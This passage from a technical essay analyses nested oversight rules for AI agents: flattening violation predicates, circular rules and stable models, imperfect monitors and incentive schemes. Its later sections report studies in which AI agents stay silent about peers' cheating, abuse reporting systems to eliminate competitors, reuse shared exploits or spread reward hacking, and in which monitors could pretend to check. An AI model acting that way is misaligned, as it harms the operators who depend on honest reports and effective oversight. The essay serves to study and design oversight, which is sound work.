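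### How to flatten R2, R3 and R4

If a language has no violation predicate, an author can replace "A violates R1" with the events that make it true. This is called flattening, and it works from the bottom of the chain upwards:

1. Write down the events that violate R1. A violates it by sending a customer record outside the company at some time t.
2. Put those events into the condition of R2. If A sends a record out at time t, M must report it by t + 24.
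3. Write down the events that violate and fulfil R2. M violates it if A sends a record out at t and M hasn't reported it by t + 24. M fulfils it if M reports the leak at some time v between t and t + 24.
4. Put those events into R3 and R4, and continue upwards if other rules depend on them.

The result no longer mentions any violation or fulfilment:

| Rule | Flattened version |
|---|---|
| R2 | If A leaks a record at t, M must report it by t + 24. |
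| R3 | If A leaks a record at t and M does not report it by t + 24, S must suspend M by t + 26. |
| R4 | If A leaks a record at t and M reports it at v, no later than t + 24, S must answer by v + 8. |

The flattened R3 applies in the same situations as the original, because "M violates R2" and "A leaks a record and M doesn't report it in time" describe the same sequences of events. The method works whenever an author can define each violation in terms of recorded events and no rule depends on itself. If a violation depends on a judgement, such as whether a delay was "undue", the record has to include that judgement as an event.

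Custard is good evidence that flattening can handle complicated rules. Its database contains only events, such as leaks and reports. Chopra and Singh translate its norms into SQL, the standard database query language, by replacing each mention of a violation with a query about those events. So every nested norm that Custard can translate has a flat equivalent, though the flat version may be far too long to write by hand.

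Temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time, gives a similar result. In a survey in Villata's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and Mehdi Dastani give a formula for the violation of an obligation with a deadline. It is true when the deadline has arrived, the required state is false, and neither had come about between the obligation taking effect and now. The formula refers only to the present and the past, so someone writing rules can use it as the condition of a further obligation.

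### What flattening costs

With violation predicates, adding an exception for auditors means changing only R1. In the flattened version, the exception has to be added to R2, R3 and R4 as well. If somebody updates R2 but forgets R3, M no longer has to report a transfer to the auditors, but S must still suspend M for not reporting it.

Deadlines cause similar trouble, because a new time limit for M has to go into R3 and R4 as well as R2.

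Flattening also increases the number of rules. Suppose A is subject to 50 rules, M must report any breach of them, and S must suspend M for any missed report. With violation predicates, two general rules cover the reporting and suspension, for a total of 52. The flattened version needs a reporting rule and a suspension rule for each of the 50, for a total of 150. Adding a general version of R4 brings the totals to 53 and 200.

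Rules also become longer, since each one repeats the conditions of those below it. In a simple chain, this adds only one condition per level. But if each rule refers to two violations of the rule below it, as a rule about second offences might, the number of copies doubles at every level, and a rule ten levels up contains 1,024 copies of the original condition.

Software can do most of this work. The company could keep the rules with violation predicates as its official version and generate the flattened rules from them after every change. That would prevent the mistakes with auditors and deadlines, though people who read the generated rules might struggle to see why S has to suspend M.

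Generating the rules in advance doesn't cover rules that appear while the agents are working. If S gives A a new rule, a general reporting rule applies to it immediately, but the flattened set has no reporting rule for it until somebody runs the program again. Until then, M has no duty to report breaches of the new rule.

### Rules that flattening cannot reproduce

Some chains of violations have no fixed length. Suppose the company has two monitors, and each must report any violation by the other within 24 hours, including a violation of this rule. If A leaks a record and the first monitor doesn't report it, that monitor commits a violation at hour 24. If the second monitor doesn't report that failure, it commits a violation at hour 48, and the first can commit another at hour 72. Three flattened rules would cover these failures but not one at hour 96. Thirty rules would be enough for a project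 that lasts 30 days, but no finite list of such rules would be enough for a project with no end date.

A language with recursion, in which a definition can refer to itself, may avoid this problem. FORGE allows recursive conditions on how events depend on each other, so a policy author might define a chain of missed reports of any length, which would in effect be a violation predicate.

Rules about all present and future norms are also impossible to flatten, because the author would have to list the events that violate norms nobody has written yet. Storing the norms as data partly solves this. If every norm in a table has an agent and a forbidden action, one rule can require M to report whenever an agent performs an action that the table lists as forbidden for it, and the rule automatically covers new entries. However, this works only for norms that fit the table's columns, and a norm with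 an unusual exception or deadline may not.

Plain language makes such rules easy to write. In the experiments of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents' instructions make everyone responsible for reporting violations of the system's norms. A language model then judges whether an agent violated any of them. The list of norms is inserted into the model's instructions, so adding a norm doesn't require a new reporting rule.

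The wording is less useful as a version of R2 because the same instructions label reporting as optional, so it is unclear whether an agent that stays silent violates anything. The judge would also have trouble detecting a failure to report, since it receives the recent actions of only one agent. To decide whether M failed to report A, it would need A's actions as well. Even if the judge had this information, a company would have to consider how reliable the model's judgements are.

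### The dispute about temporal logic

Flattening into temporal logic assumes that this logic can describe violations correctly. Governatori, one of the developers of reparation chains, has argued that it misrepresents obligations whose violation can be compensated. Alechina, Logan and Dastani restate his example, which has three rules:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation.
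- Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose somebody collects personal and medical information without authorisation and then destroys the personal information. The destruction excuses only the collection of personal information, so collecting the medical information is still a violation. But in Governatori's translation into linear temporal logic, which describes a single sequence of moments, every formula is true of this sequence, so the violation seems to count as compliance.

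Alechina, Logan and Dastani reply that the fault lies in the translation, which represents "permitted" as "will happen at some time" and "forbidden" as "will never happen". The third rule becomes "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information". Once somebody has collected personal information, even illegally, the formula rules nothing out.

They instead write formulas that sort whole sequences of events into three groups:

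- Fully compliant: nobody collects either kind of information without authorisation.
- Weakly compliant: somebody collects personal information without authorisation, but destruction follows every time, and nobody collects medical information without authorisation.
- Violating: somebody collects medical information without authorisation, or collects personal information without authorisation and destruction never follows.

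Every possible sequence belongs to exactly one group, and Governatori's example is in the third. The reply shows that linear temporal logic can identify the violations in this case. The middle group also separates excused breaches from full compliance, which a single yes-or-no formula would not do.

However, the reply has the usual drawback of flattening. The original third rule depends on whether collecting personal information is permitted, but the formulas replace this with a condition about the court's authorisation. If a new law also permitted collection with the person's consent, somebody would have to add consent to all three formulas. The dispute therefore leaves the choice between the two styles open. Temporal logic can define when somebody has broken a rule, but an author who uses it this way loses the link between one rule and another.

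The formulas also set no deadline for destroying the information, so nobody could ever prove from a log that it won't be destroyed later. Alechina, Logan and Dastani acknowledge that a real rule would have a time limit.

### The case for stateless policies

A company might reasonably prefer a language that can't express any of this. An engine that looks only at the current request can answer quickly because it doesn't have to search a growing history, and gaps in that history can't affect its answers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats a trustworthy record of where information came from as a prerequisite for rules that depend on the past.

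Simple policies are also easier to analyse. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that translates Cedar policies into a form that automatic solvers can process. The translation is sound, complete and decidable, so a solver can in principle always reach the correct answer. A company could check whether any possible request would let A email a customer record to an outsider, instead of testing addresses one by one.

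Guarantees of this kind can require very large programs when rules depend on history. Alechina, Logan and Dastani report that the size of a program that monitors a linear temporal logic formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. To give a sense of scale, 2 to the power of 2⁵ is about 4 billion. Many useful formulas need far smaller programs than this worst case, but flattening makes formulas longer.

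A company can combine the two approaches. Cedar could block the leaks it recognises and enforce any loss of permission, while a separate program with a clock applies R2 to R4 in a language such as Custard. When S suspends M, that program would record the suspension in the entity store, and Cedar would block M's next call. The Cedar policies would remain simple enough to analyse, but the analysis would cover only how they use the record of suspensions. The company would have to test separately whether that record is correct.

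## Checking nested rules for circularity and changing verdicts

A program that applies R2 to R4 can trigger a suspension without anyone rereading the rules, so the company should check the rules before switching the program on. Two faults are hard to spot by reading one rule at a time. Rules can depend on each other in a circle, which may leave the program with no answer or with several. A verdict can also appear and then disappear after somebody has acted on it.

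### Drawing what depends on what

A drawing is enough to find most circularity in the rules. It shows every violation and fulfilment that the rules mention, with an arrow to each from the things that decide it. An arrow is labelled "not" if the violation or fulfilment depends on the absence of something.

```
leak          -->  violated(R1)
violated(R1)  -->  violated(R2)   <-- not --  timely report
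violated(R2)  -->  violated(R3)   <-- not --  timely suspension
violated(R1)  -->  fulfilled(R2)  <---------  timely report
fulfilled(R2) -->  violated(R4)   <-- not --  timely answer
```

No path of arrows leads back to where it began, so R1 to R4 pass.

Some arrows are easy to miss. "Unless" and "except" imply a "not". So does fulfilled(R1), because A fulfils R1, a prohibition, by not breaking it. A phrase such as "any rule" or "in good standing" adds an arrow from every rule in the set, including the rule that contains the phrase.

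### A rule violated exactly when it is not

Suppose the company wants S to be able to tell a quiet day from a broken monitor, and adds a rule:

- R5: If nobody violates any rule on a given day, M must send S an all-clear by midnight, which counts as part of that day.

On Tuesday nobody breaks R1 to R4, and M sends nothing. Whether or not M's silence counts as a violation of R5, the result is a contradiction. If the silence violates R5, then Tuesday had a violation, so R5 didn't require an all-clear and the silence wasn't a violation. If the silence doesn't violate R5, then Tuesday had no violations, so R5 did require an all-clear and the silence was a violation.

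Testing may well miss this contradiction, because it doesn't arise when M sends the all-clear, or on a day when A leaks a record, since R5 then requires nothing. Changing "any rule" to "any other rule" removes the contradiction.

### Two rules that excuse each other

Now suppose that two monitors, M and N, share the job of reviewing A's transcripts, and the company doesn't want to blame both for one missed review:

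- R6: M must review the day's transcripts by midnight, unless N violates R7.
- R7: N must review the day's transcripts by midnight, unless M violates R6.

If neither does the review, the rules support two consistent readings equally. Either M is in violation and N has an excuse, or N is in violation and M has an excuse.

With a third monitor, there is no consistent reading if each monitor has an excuse whenever the next one in the circle is in violation and nobody does the review. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, distinguish odd and even loops over negation. A loop with an odd number of "not" arrows has no consistent reading unless something outside the loop settles the matter, while a loop with two, four or six can have several.

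A loop without any "not" causes a different problem. Suppose M counts as in breach whenever N does, and N whenever M does. The two rules then allow the conclusion that both are in breach, even if both have behaved perfectly, because each breach is supported only by the other. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023) warns against the same mistake in access control, where a system should not grant access if the only reason is the assumption that it should.

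### Putting the rules in order

Stratification orders rules so that none depends on its own negation. It assigns every fact a level. A conclusion must be at least as high as anything it depends on, and strictly higher than anything whose absence it depends on.

| Level | Facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Leaks, reports, suspensions, answers |
| 1 | violated(R1) |
| 2 | violated(R2), fulfilled(R2) |
| 3 | violated(R3), violated(R4) |

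A program can then work upwards, finishing each level before it tests whether something on that level is absent. R5 doesn't fit into any such table, because "somebody violated a rule" must be at least as high as violated(R5), but violated(R5) must be strictly higher than "somebody violated a rule".

A rule can fail this test and still work. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* gives the example of a two-person game in which a position is winning if some move leads to a position that is not winning. This defines winning in terms of not winning, but it works as long as the game can't return to an earlier position.

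Companies that combine their rules with a supplier's or customer's should repeat the test on the combined set, since a circular dependency may involve rules from both companies. According to *Nonmonotonic Trust Management for P2P Applications*, circular references are unavoidable in trust systems, and one can't expect their policies to be stratified.

### Finding the consistent readings

A stable model is a set of conclusions that the rules support without circular reasoning. The definition comes from Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, and amounts to checking a guess:

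1. Guess which violations there are.
2. Strike out every rule that requires the absence of something in the guess.
3. Delete the remaining "not" conditions, because the guess satisfies them.
4. Starting from the recorded events alone, derive everything that follows from what is left.
5. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is a stable model.

For R6 and R7, on a day when neither monitor does the review, there are four guesses to check:

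| Guess | What the remaining rules give | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | M violates R6 and N violates R7 | No |
| Both violations | Nothing | No |
| Only M's violation | M violates R6 | Yes |
| Only N's violation | N violates R7 | Yes |

If we assume that R5 is violated on the quiet Tuesday, the rules derive no violation, but if we assume that it is not, they derive one. In the shared-blame case, the fourth step derives nothing, because no recorded event triggers the circular rules. Gelfond and Lifschitz show that stratified rules always have exactly one stable model.

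*Founded Semantics and Constraint Semantics of Logic Rules* (2016) describes the main alternative, which is to give one answer and mark whatever the rules don't determine with a third value, "undefined". A bad rule then affects fewer verdicts. If the company uses stable models to check a whole week's log, R5's contradiction on Tuesday leaves the week with no stable model, so the program returns no verdict on Monday's leak either. With the third value, only Tuesday's R5 is undefined.

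The third value loses information too. In both stable models of R6 and R7, some monitor is in violation, so a rule such as "if either monitor is in violation, S must do the review" would apply in both. With the third value, M's and N's violations are both undefined, and so is S's duty.

A company using this approach must also decide how to treat undefined verdicts. *JustAct* (2025), a framework for agents from several organisations, treats them as not true. This is cautious for permissions, because an undefined permission grants nothing, but for violations it would mean that nobody had to respond to M's silence.

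### What the eFLINT semantics makes checkable

The original eFLINT interpreter didn't warn rule authors about circles. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe its method as greedy, because it escaped a circle by making something true that should have been false. It would probably have reported a violation of R5 and picked one of the two monitors under R6 and R7.

The interpreter's answers could even depend on names. In one example, an administrator controls any dataset that nobody else controls. After Amy took control of some X-ray data, the interpreter still listed the administrator as a controller, but it no longer did so when the type "user" was renamed "agent".

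In 2025 Esterhuyse and colleagues gave eFLINT a stable model semantics by translating it into the language of Clingo, a program that searches for stable models. Clingo finds no model for a rule like R5 and two for a pair like R6 and R7. The old and new interpreters gave different results only in tests where a conclusion depended on the absence of something, as in the X-ray example.

The translation places violated duties in states and prohibited acts in the steps between them, and the program recomputes both for each state. Only one rule carries facts from one state to the next, and it keeps whatever an action created until another action ends it. A circle of rules can therefore cause a contradiction only if all its dependencies lie within one state.

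Authors can also search for scenarios with a given property. Esterhuyse and colleagues looked for a run of up to 1,000 states in which agents performed only permitted acts and yet somebody violated a duty. They found none at first because nothing in the example advanced time, so no deadline passed. After adding a clock, they found a run in which Dan accessed the X-ray data and failed to notify Amy in time. The company should check that its own search can find a failure it already knows is possible, such as a missed report under R2.

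A search that covers rules like R5 can also mislead. A run in which M stays silent on a quiet day has no stable model, so the search leaves it out. Every run the search returns contains an all-clear or some other violation, which wrongly suggests that M never fails. Gupta and colleagues explain that a constraint that excludes unwanted scenarios is a special case of an odd loop. R5 accidentally acts as such a constraint, so the company should check for circularity before it trusts a search.

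Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that neither interpreter can report how a fact came to be true or false, and that diagnosing circularity in a complex specification can be very difficult.

### Letting time break the circle

R5 becomes consistent if its condition is checked at an earlier moment: "If nobody has violated any rule by 11 p.m., M must send an all-clear by midnight." M's silence now becomes a violation only at midnight, so it can't change whether the condition was true at 11.

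Similarly, the company could give M until 8 p.m. to review the transcripts and N until midnight. At 8 p.m. N can't yet have violated R7, so if neither does the review, M is in violation and N has an excuse. This leaves only one possible answer, but M is always the one blamed.

Time prevents circularity here, as it does in the game that can't return to an earlier position. Levels are assigned to possible violations, according to when they would occur, instead of to rules. If every violation depends only on earlier ones, there is exactly one stable model. Most oversight rules already have this form, because the response to a breach is due after the breach. Even a rule that requires two monitors to report each other's missed reports is safe if each report is due later than the missed report it covers.

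The remedy fails if two rules reach their verdicts at the same moment, as R6 and R7 originally did. It also fails if the program's clock is too coarse. For example, if the log records only dates, 11 p.m. and midnight count as the same moment, and R5's contradiction comes back.

In eFLINT, a "Holds when" clause can make the rules circular because it takes effect in the same state as the violation it mentions, whereas a "Creates" clause takes effect in the next state.

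### A deadline that refers to its own rule

One rule in Custard's health-data example seems circular. The commitment Declare gives the provider 10 days to declare a health coach out of compliance, counted from when Declare itself is detached. In a diagram with one box per norm, Declare would have an arrow to itself.

The circle disappears in a drawing with one box per life event:

```
sign-up, count of violations
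    -->  detached Declare
    -->  deadline for the declaration
    -->  discharged or violated Declare
```

Chopra and Singh define a norm as detached when its create and detach events have both occurred. This definition does not depend on the discharge clause, which contains the deadline. The program can therefore work out the deadline before checking whether the provider made the declaration in time.

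In Custard, a norm's name is an abbreviation for its full text. This creates a small formal problem for Declare, which would never end if written out in full because each copy would contain another. But the program uses the inner copy only to find the moment of detachment, so an author can leave the deadline out of that copy without changing the result.

The rule would cause a problem if it used "violated Declare + 10" instead of "detached Declare + 10". The program would need the deadline to determine whether the provider has violated the commitment, but it would need the time of the violation to find the deadline. Under Custard's definitions, a violation would require an earlier violation, and there never is one, so the provider could ignore the duty forever without violating it.

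### No verdict before the deadline

Suppose a program applies the condition "A leaked a record and there is no report". At hour 10 the condition is true, so the program records a violation of R2 and S suspends M. When M reports at hour 20, four hours before its deadline, the violation disappears from the results, but M has already been suspended for part of the day despite complying with R2.

At hour 10, no report has arrived, but one still could in the next 14 hours. Its absence becomes final only when the deadline passes. Custard dates a missing report to its deadline, and the queries it generates return only results dated before the current moment, so the violation can't appear at hour 10.

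A verdict based on a running total can also change. Suppose S must act if more than 1,000 leaked records are still outside the company at the end of the month. If A leaks 1,200 records on day 5 and recovers 400 on day 8, a program that decides on day 6 that S must act has to withdraw that verdict on day 8.

Designers can find such faults by replaying a finished log hour by hour, noting the verdicts at each step, and checking why any verdict disappears.

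The replay should include a report at exactly hour 24. Custard's periods exclude their last moment, so this report would be late, though many people would say it arrived "within 24 hours". If one rule excludes the last moment and another includes it, S might have to both suspend M for missing the deadline and answer M for meeting it.

### Custard's two guarantees

Chopra and Singh prove two theorems about their language. The stability theorem is that once an event has occurred, it stays in the results as the log grows. This includes events such as "M violated R2". In their notation, if log M contains everything in log L and perhaps more, then for any expression X:

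Xᴸ ⊆ Xᴹ

The double brackets stand for all the instances of X that a log gives. The proof starts with single recorded events, which nobody deletes, and works up to longer expressions. Combining two lasting results with "and" or "or" gives another lasting result. "Except" and totals are difficult because new events could overturn their results. The proof therefore evaluates them only after the period ends, when the relevant part of the log should stay the same.

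The safety theorem is that a finite log always gives finite results. Without a restriction, rules about things that haven't happened could break this guarantee. For example, "M must review every record that nobody has reviewed" could create a duty for every possible record number. Custard prevents this by requiring something on the left of "except", so the author has to write "stored records except reviewed records". The results can then include only records that the company has stored. The proof again works up from single events, showing that each "except" selects only from lists that are already finite.

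### Evidence that arrives late

The stability proof assumes that nobody adds an event to a period that has already ended. Real logs don't always behave like that. If a mail filter holds M's hour-23 report until hour 32, and sending it counts as reporting, the verdicts change as follows:

| Hour | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | No report | M has violated R2. |
| 25 | S suspends M | S has fulfilled R3. |
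| 32 | A report dated hour 23 | M fulfilled R2, and R3 never applied. S violated R4 at hour 31. |

S has followed every verdict it received, but has now broken a rule. R4 gave S eight hours from hour 23 to answer, and the report arrived after that deadline. Counting the eight hours from when S receives the report would fix this, and the company should look for the same fault in any duty to respond to a message.

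The company also needs to store both when each event happened and when the log received it. Custard stores only when the event happened. If an auditor later asked who was in violation at hour 25, such a log would show that M had done nothing wrong, and the suspension would look groundless. With both times, the auditor can see what S knew at hour 25 as well as what had really happened.

If S overturns a finding, the company should add the reversal to the log instead of deleting the finding. Both decisions are events, so "S found at hour 24 that M violated R2" remains true even if S reverses the finding at hour 33. A reversal doesn't undo what other agents did in the meantime, so the rules must also provide for consequences such as reinstating M.

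The company could wait a few hours after each deadline before acting, or set a date after which new evidence no longer changes a verdict. Waiting reduces mistakes but leaves a silent monitor in place for longer. A final date gives certainty but leaves some wrong verdicts uncorrected. The stability theorem doesn't help with this choice, and Chopra and Singh leave events whose occurrence is uncertain to future work.

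### How long a chain can get

In a system where two monitors must report each other's violations within 24 hours, a leak that nobody reports adds one level to the chain each day. The chain can therefore have at most 30 levels in 30 days. If the monitors had two hours to report, the limit for the same period would be 360. In general, the number of levels is at most the length of the period divided by the shortest time allowed for a response.

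The bound holds only if there is a minimum deadline length. If a missed report had to be reported "immediately", the second monitor would be in violation at the same moment as the first, and the chain could grow without limit at hour 24. Even if every deadline were longer than zero, infinitely many could pass within 48 hours if the first were 24 hours and each later one were half as long as the one before.

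A program may never finish working through such a chain. Esterhuyse and colleagues note that Clingo runs forever on a rule that keeps wrapping an expression in another copy of itself, and they don't try to solve this for eFLINT. A duty to report a failure to report a failure to report has the same form. *JustAct* avoids endless reasoning by limiting the number of inference steps, to 30,000 in its case study. The company could also set a limit, but the program should alert a person on reaching it, since stopping silently would look the same as finding no further violations.

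Violations can multiply quickly even when the number of levels is limited. If two agents must separately report every missed report, each failure can lead to two more. If every report is missed, there would be 2 violations at the first level, 4 at the second and about 1.07 billion at the thirtieth. The company can avoid this by letting one report cover every open violation, or by sending any failure beyond the second or third level directly to a person.

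## Monitoring nested rules when the overseers can fail

R4 is easy to apply because S learns from M's report that there is something to answer. R3 is harder because it depends on M not having sent a report. To know that M has violated R2, S has to know that A leaked a record, that 24 hours have passed since the leak, and that no report of it has arrived. S can check the last two with a clock and its inbox. But if S hears about leaks only from M, it can't tell an unreported leak from no leak, so R3 will never apply.

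Anyone who wants to know whether S violated R3 needs the same information, plus the time when S suspended M. They can't rely on S to supply this information, just as S can't rely on M.

### A hundred leaks

Suppose A leaks 100 records in a year. M notices 80 of the leaks and reports 70 of them in time. The number of times M violates R2 depends on what triggers the rule.

| R2 applies when | M's violations | Where the evidence is |
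|---|---|---|
| A leaks a record | 30 | M's own log shows 10, and only other sources show the remaining 20 |
| M records a leak | 10 | M's own log |

The second version works only alongside the separate duty to review what A does. Without that duty, M would have violated nothing if it had noticed only 70 leaks and reported them all, even though S would have received the same 70 reports.

Under the first version, M would still have 30 violations in that case, but they would be hard to prove. S can find the 10 cases where M noticed a leak and didn't report it, provided that M can't edit its log. Only someone independent of M can find the other 20.

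If an auditor checks a random quarter of A's outgoing messages, they will find on average 25 of the leaks, including 7.5 of the 30 that M failed to report in time. About four in five such audits would find between 5 and 10 of those 30. Multiplying the number found by four gives a rough estimate of M's failures over the year.

An audit like this is good at exposing a monitor that often fails. If M misses ten reports, there is only about a 6% chance that the audit finds none of them. But a single missed report goes undetected three times in four, and R3 is a rule about single missed reports. If S also acts on only two thirds of the failures the auditor passes on to it, M's 30 failures will lead to 5 responses on average.

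The audit also comes too late for R3 as written, because S's two hours ran out 26 hours after each leak. If an auditor discovers the failure, the two hours should start when S receives the finding.

The company can get faster evidence by planting test leaks. It sends made-up customer records to an outside address that it controls and sees whether M reports them within 24 hours. The company knows when each record left, so it doesn't rely on M to learn of the leak. The rules have to cover these tests, though, because a made-up record isn't a customer record, and M could ignore it without violating R2 as written. The tests will also overstate M's performance if M can tell them apart from real leaks.

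### Monitors that cannot see everything

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, describe a monitor that can run only certain yes-or-no tests on each state of a system. It can't distinguish histories that produce the same results throughout. Its verdict on whether there was a violation is "true" if every history that fits the results contains one, "false" if none does, and "undefined" if only some do.

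In their example, a road has a limit of 60 mph, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. The verdict is "true" for a car at 80 and "undefined" for a car at 60 or 70, because the camera cannot distinguish those two speeds.

If a better camera is too expensive, the authorities can weaken the norm to one that the camera can fully check, such as "no driving above 70". Anyone who breaks the weaker norm also breaks the original, so nobody is fined wrongly, but drivers at 70 are not fined at all. The paper gives a method for finding the best replacement and proves that any other norm the camera can fully check without wrongly accusing anyone misses at least as many violations. The method takes exponential time in the worst case, and the paper shows that a much faster one is unlikely to exist.

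For a duty such as R2, the method narrows the condition and the deadline to cases the monitor can detect with certainty, and widens the required act to include anything that might count as doing it. For example, under a weakened R2, M would owe a report only if the mail gateway recognised a customer record in the message, and any message from M to S mentioning the leak would count as a report.

This works for R3, because S will suspend M only for real failures. It doesn't work for R4, because if any message that mentions the leak counts as a report, S may have to answer one that says only "busy, will look at this later". The company needs a second approximation for R4, with a narrow definition of a report. Similarly, a reward for a quarter without leaks shouldn't depend on whether the monitor found any, because it may have missed some.

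#### Working out what nobody saw

A monitor can sometimes infer a violation from its effects. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives the example of robots that move between offices and must not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The monitor knows that a robot started in office E. One step later, a camera records it leaving office A, so it must have moved from E to A in between. Another robot was in A at the time, so the move was a violation, even though no camera recorded it.

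The monitors were tested in simulations with up to 250 robots and 500 offices. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, a monitor that used only observed moves detected 31% of the violations, while one that also inferred unseen moves detected 52%. The second monitor identified the forbidden move in 40% of all violations. In the other 12%, it detected that a robot had broken the norm but could not identify the move.

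That last group is a problem for nested rules. Suppose an outsider writes to the company and quotes a customer's record. The record has got out, but if no log shows the message that contained it, nobody knows when M's 24 hours began. The company could add a rule that M's time starts, at the latest, when such a letter arrives. Inferring from the leaked record that A violated R1 is also less reliable than in the simulated offices, where only the robots' own actions change anything. A hacker might have taken the record, in which case A didn't violate R1 and M had nothing to report under R2.

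Better access to evidence doesn't help if the monitor misjudges what it sees. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that look for misbehaviour by other AI systems, found that most of the models faced a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Adjusting M to notice 90 leaks instead of 80 would probably also give S more false reports to deal with.

### Paying agents to monitor each other

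R3 gives M a reason to report by threatening it with suspension. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) instead lets agents earn tokens by catching each other's violations. Agents pay one token for each post they publish on a website. When an agent submits a post, agents that are short of tokens volunteer to check it, and the system picks one at random. The checker earns tokens only if it finds that the post breaks the rules, in which case the system discards the post. The reward depends on how common bad posts are. If one post in ten is bad, catching one earns ten tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post.

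When violations are accidental, this can achieve perfect enforcement. If enough agents care enough about future rewards, there is an equilibrium in which somebody checks every post and no bad post gets through. (In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. This one is approximate, so an agent could gain a very small amount.) But nobody checking anything is also an equilibrium, so the designer has to get agents to start in the first one.

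When violations are deliberate, perfect enforcement is impossible. If checkers caught every bad post, agents would stop submitting them. The checkers would then have nothing to find and could save effort by only pretending to check. Once they did, bad posts would get through and agents would start submitting them again.

The paper proposes tolerating a low rate of violations to keep the checkers looking. The system checks posts at random, just often enough that a bad post is worth no more to its author on average than a good one. If a bad post that gets through is worth four times as much as a good one, the system checks three quarters of all posts. Only one bad post in four then gets through, so both kinds are worth the same on average. The system checks more often when bad posts exceed the designer's target rate and less often when they fall below it. The designer can set the target as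 low as they like, but a lower target requires a larger reward for finding a bad post. At a target of 1%, the reward is 100 tokens.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, the tokens came close to the theoretically predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent, even from an extreme starting point. The agents' strategies were fixed, so the simulations don't show how AI models would behave.

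The company couldn't simply replace R3 with tokens. The agents in the model want tokens because they want to publish posts, and M has nothing to publish. The model also assumes that a check always reveals a violation and that anyone can verify the proof with almost no effort. It relies on a large pool of interchangeable checkers, but the company has only M.

But the impossibility argument does apply to the company. If A stops leaking because M is watching, M gains nothing by continuing to look, and S can't distinguish a careful monitor from an idle one. Test leaks also help here, since they give M something to find without exposing any customers.

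### Do AI agents report each other?

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of AI agents coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. The study used seven models, and each team had three agents running on one of them plus a scripted teammate. In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated. When the researchers had said that a human auditor reviewed the chat, 31.0% of the agents mentioned the cheating in their final reports, compared with 29.0% when the researchers had not said this.

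The choice of model mattered much more. The Claude models mentioned the cheating in about 87% to 97% of cases, and the others in 0% to 20%. A company that wants M to report should test the model it plans to use before relying on the threat of an audit. However, the agents were not told to report cheating, so the results show how inclined they were to report, not how well they would follow R2. The auditor could also read the confession in the chat, which made a second report less necessary.

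Agents that witness a violation may have reasons not to report it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm in which some agents used exploits that others had suggested on a message board. There is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop this. One possible explanation is that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Similarly, an agent that does the same work as A may be well placed to see A's leaks but have little interest in reporting them.

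#### Reports as weapons

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* gives agents an incentive to report one another, with bad results. The agents compete in simulations of advertising on social media, answering users' questions, and fishing in a shared lake. In each run, half the agents are "good" and half "bad". The researchers created some of the bad agents by training a model on harmful material unrelated to the simulations, such as bad medical advice, and others by instructing a model to win at all costs. Any agent can report any other, and a run lasts up to 15 rounds.

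In the simplest version, a report immediately removes its target. The bad agents used this to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained them to make false reports. With the specially trained agents, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones in the advertising and question-answering settings. In the fishing setting, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

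The researchers then tried four other versions, in which a small language model checks reports. They differ in what happens to an agent whose report the checker rejects:

| Version | Consequence of a false report |
|---|---|
| Checked | None |
| Backfire | The system removes the agent that made the report |
| RepVote | The agent's later reports count for less |
| EscRepVote | The same, but each further false report costs more than the last |

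In EscRepVote, an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

A new agent starts at 2/3. One false report reduces this to 1/3, and the agent then needs six accurate reports to return to 2/3. After two false reports, it needs 18. An agent therefore can't keep its influence indefinitely by mixing accurate reports with a steady share of false ones.

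EscRepVote ranked first or second among the five versions in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Backfire did best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random. Backfire also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects.

Reporting is optional, so none of the five versions punishes an agent for staying silent. The paper suggests compulsory reviews of other agents as future work but doesn't test them, so its results are not direct evidence about R3.

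Combining R3 with a penalty for false reports seems risky. If M is unsure whether a message contained a customer record, it might be suspended for staying silent or penalised for reporting. M will choose whichever option seems likely to bring the lighter penalty, which may not be what S needs. The company could let M file a report marked "uncertain", which would fulfil R2 and carry no penalty if it turned out to be wrong. S would then have to check that M wasn't marking everything uncertain.

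If S is also an AI agent, it may punish the wrong agent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which four players contribute to a shared pot and can then pay to punish each other. Language models often punished the wrong players, although one with 32 billion parameters mostly punished those who had contributed little. R3 reduces this risk by specifying both the offender and the penalty.

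### When an overseer accepts a violation

An overseer's failure can also encourage other agents to break the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many of the experiments, they could see a record of their teammates' work, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected.

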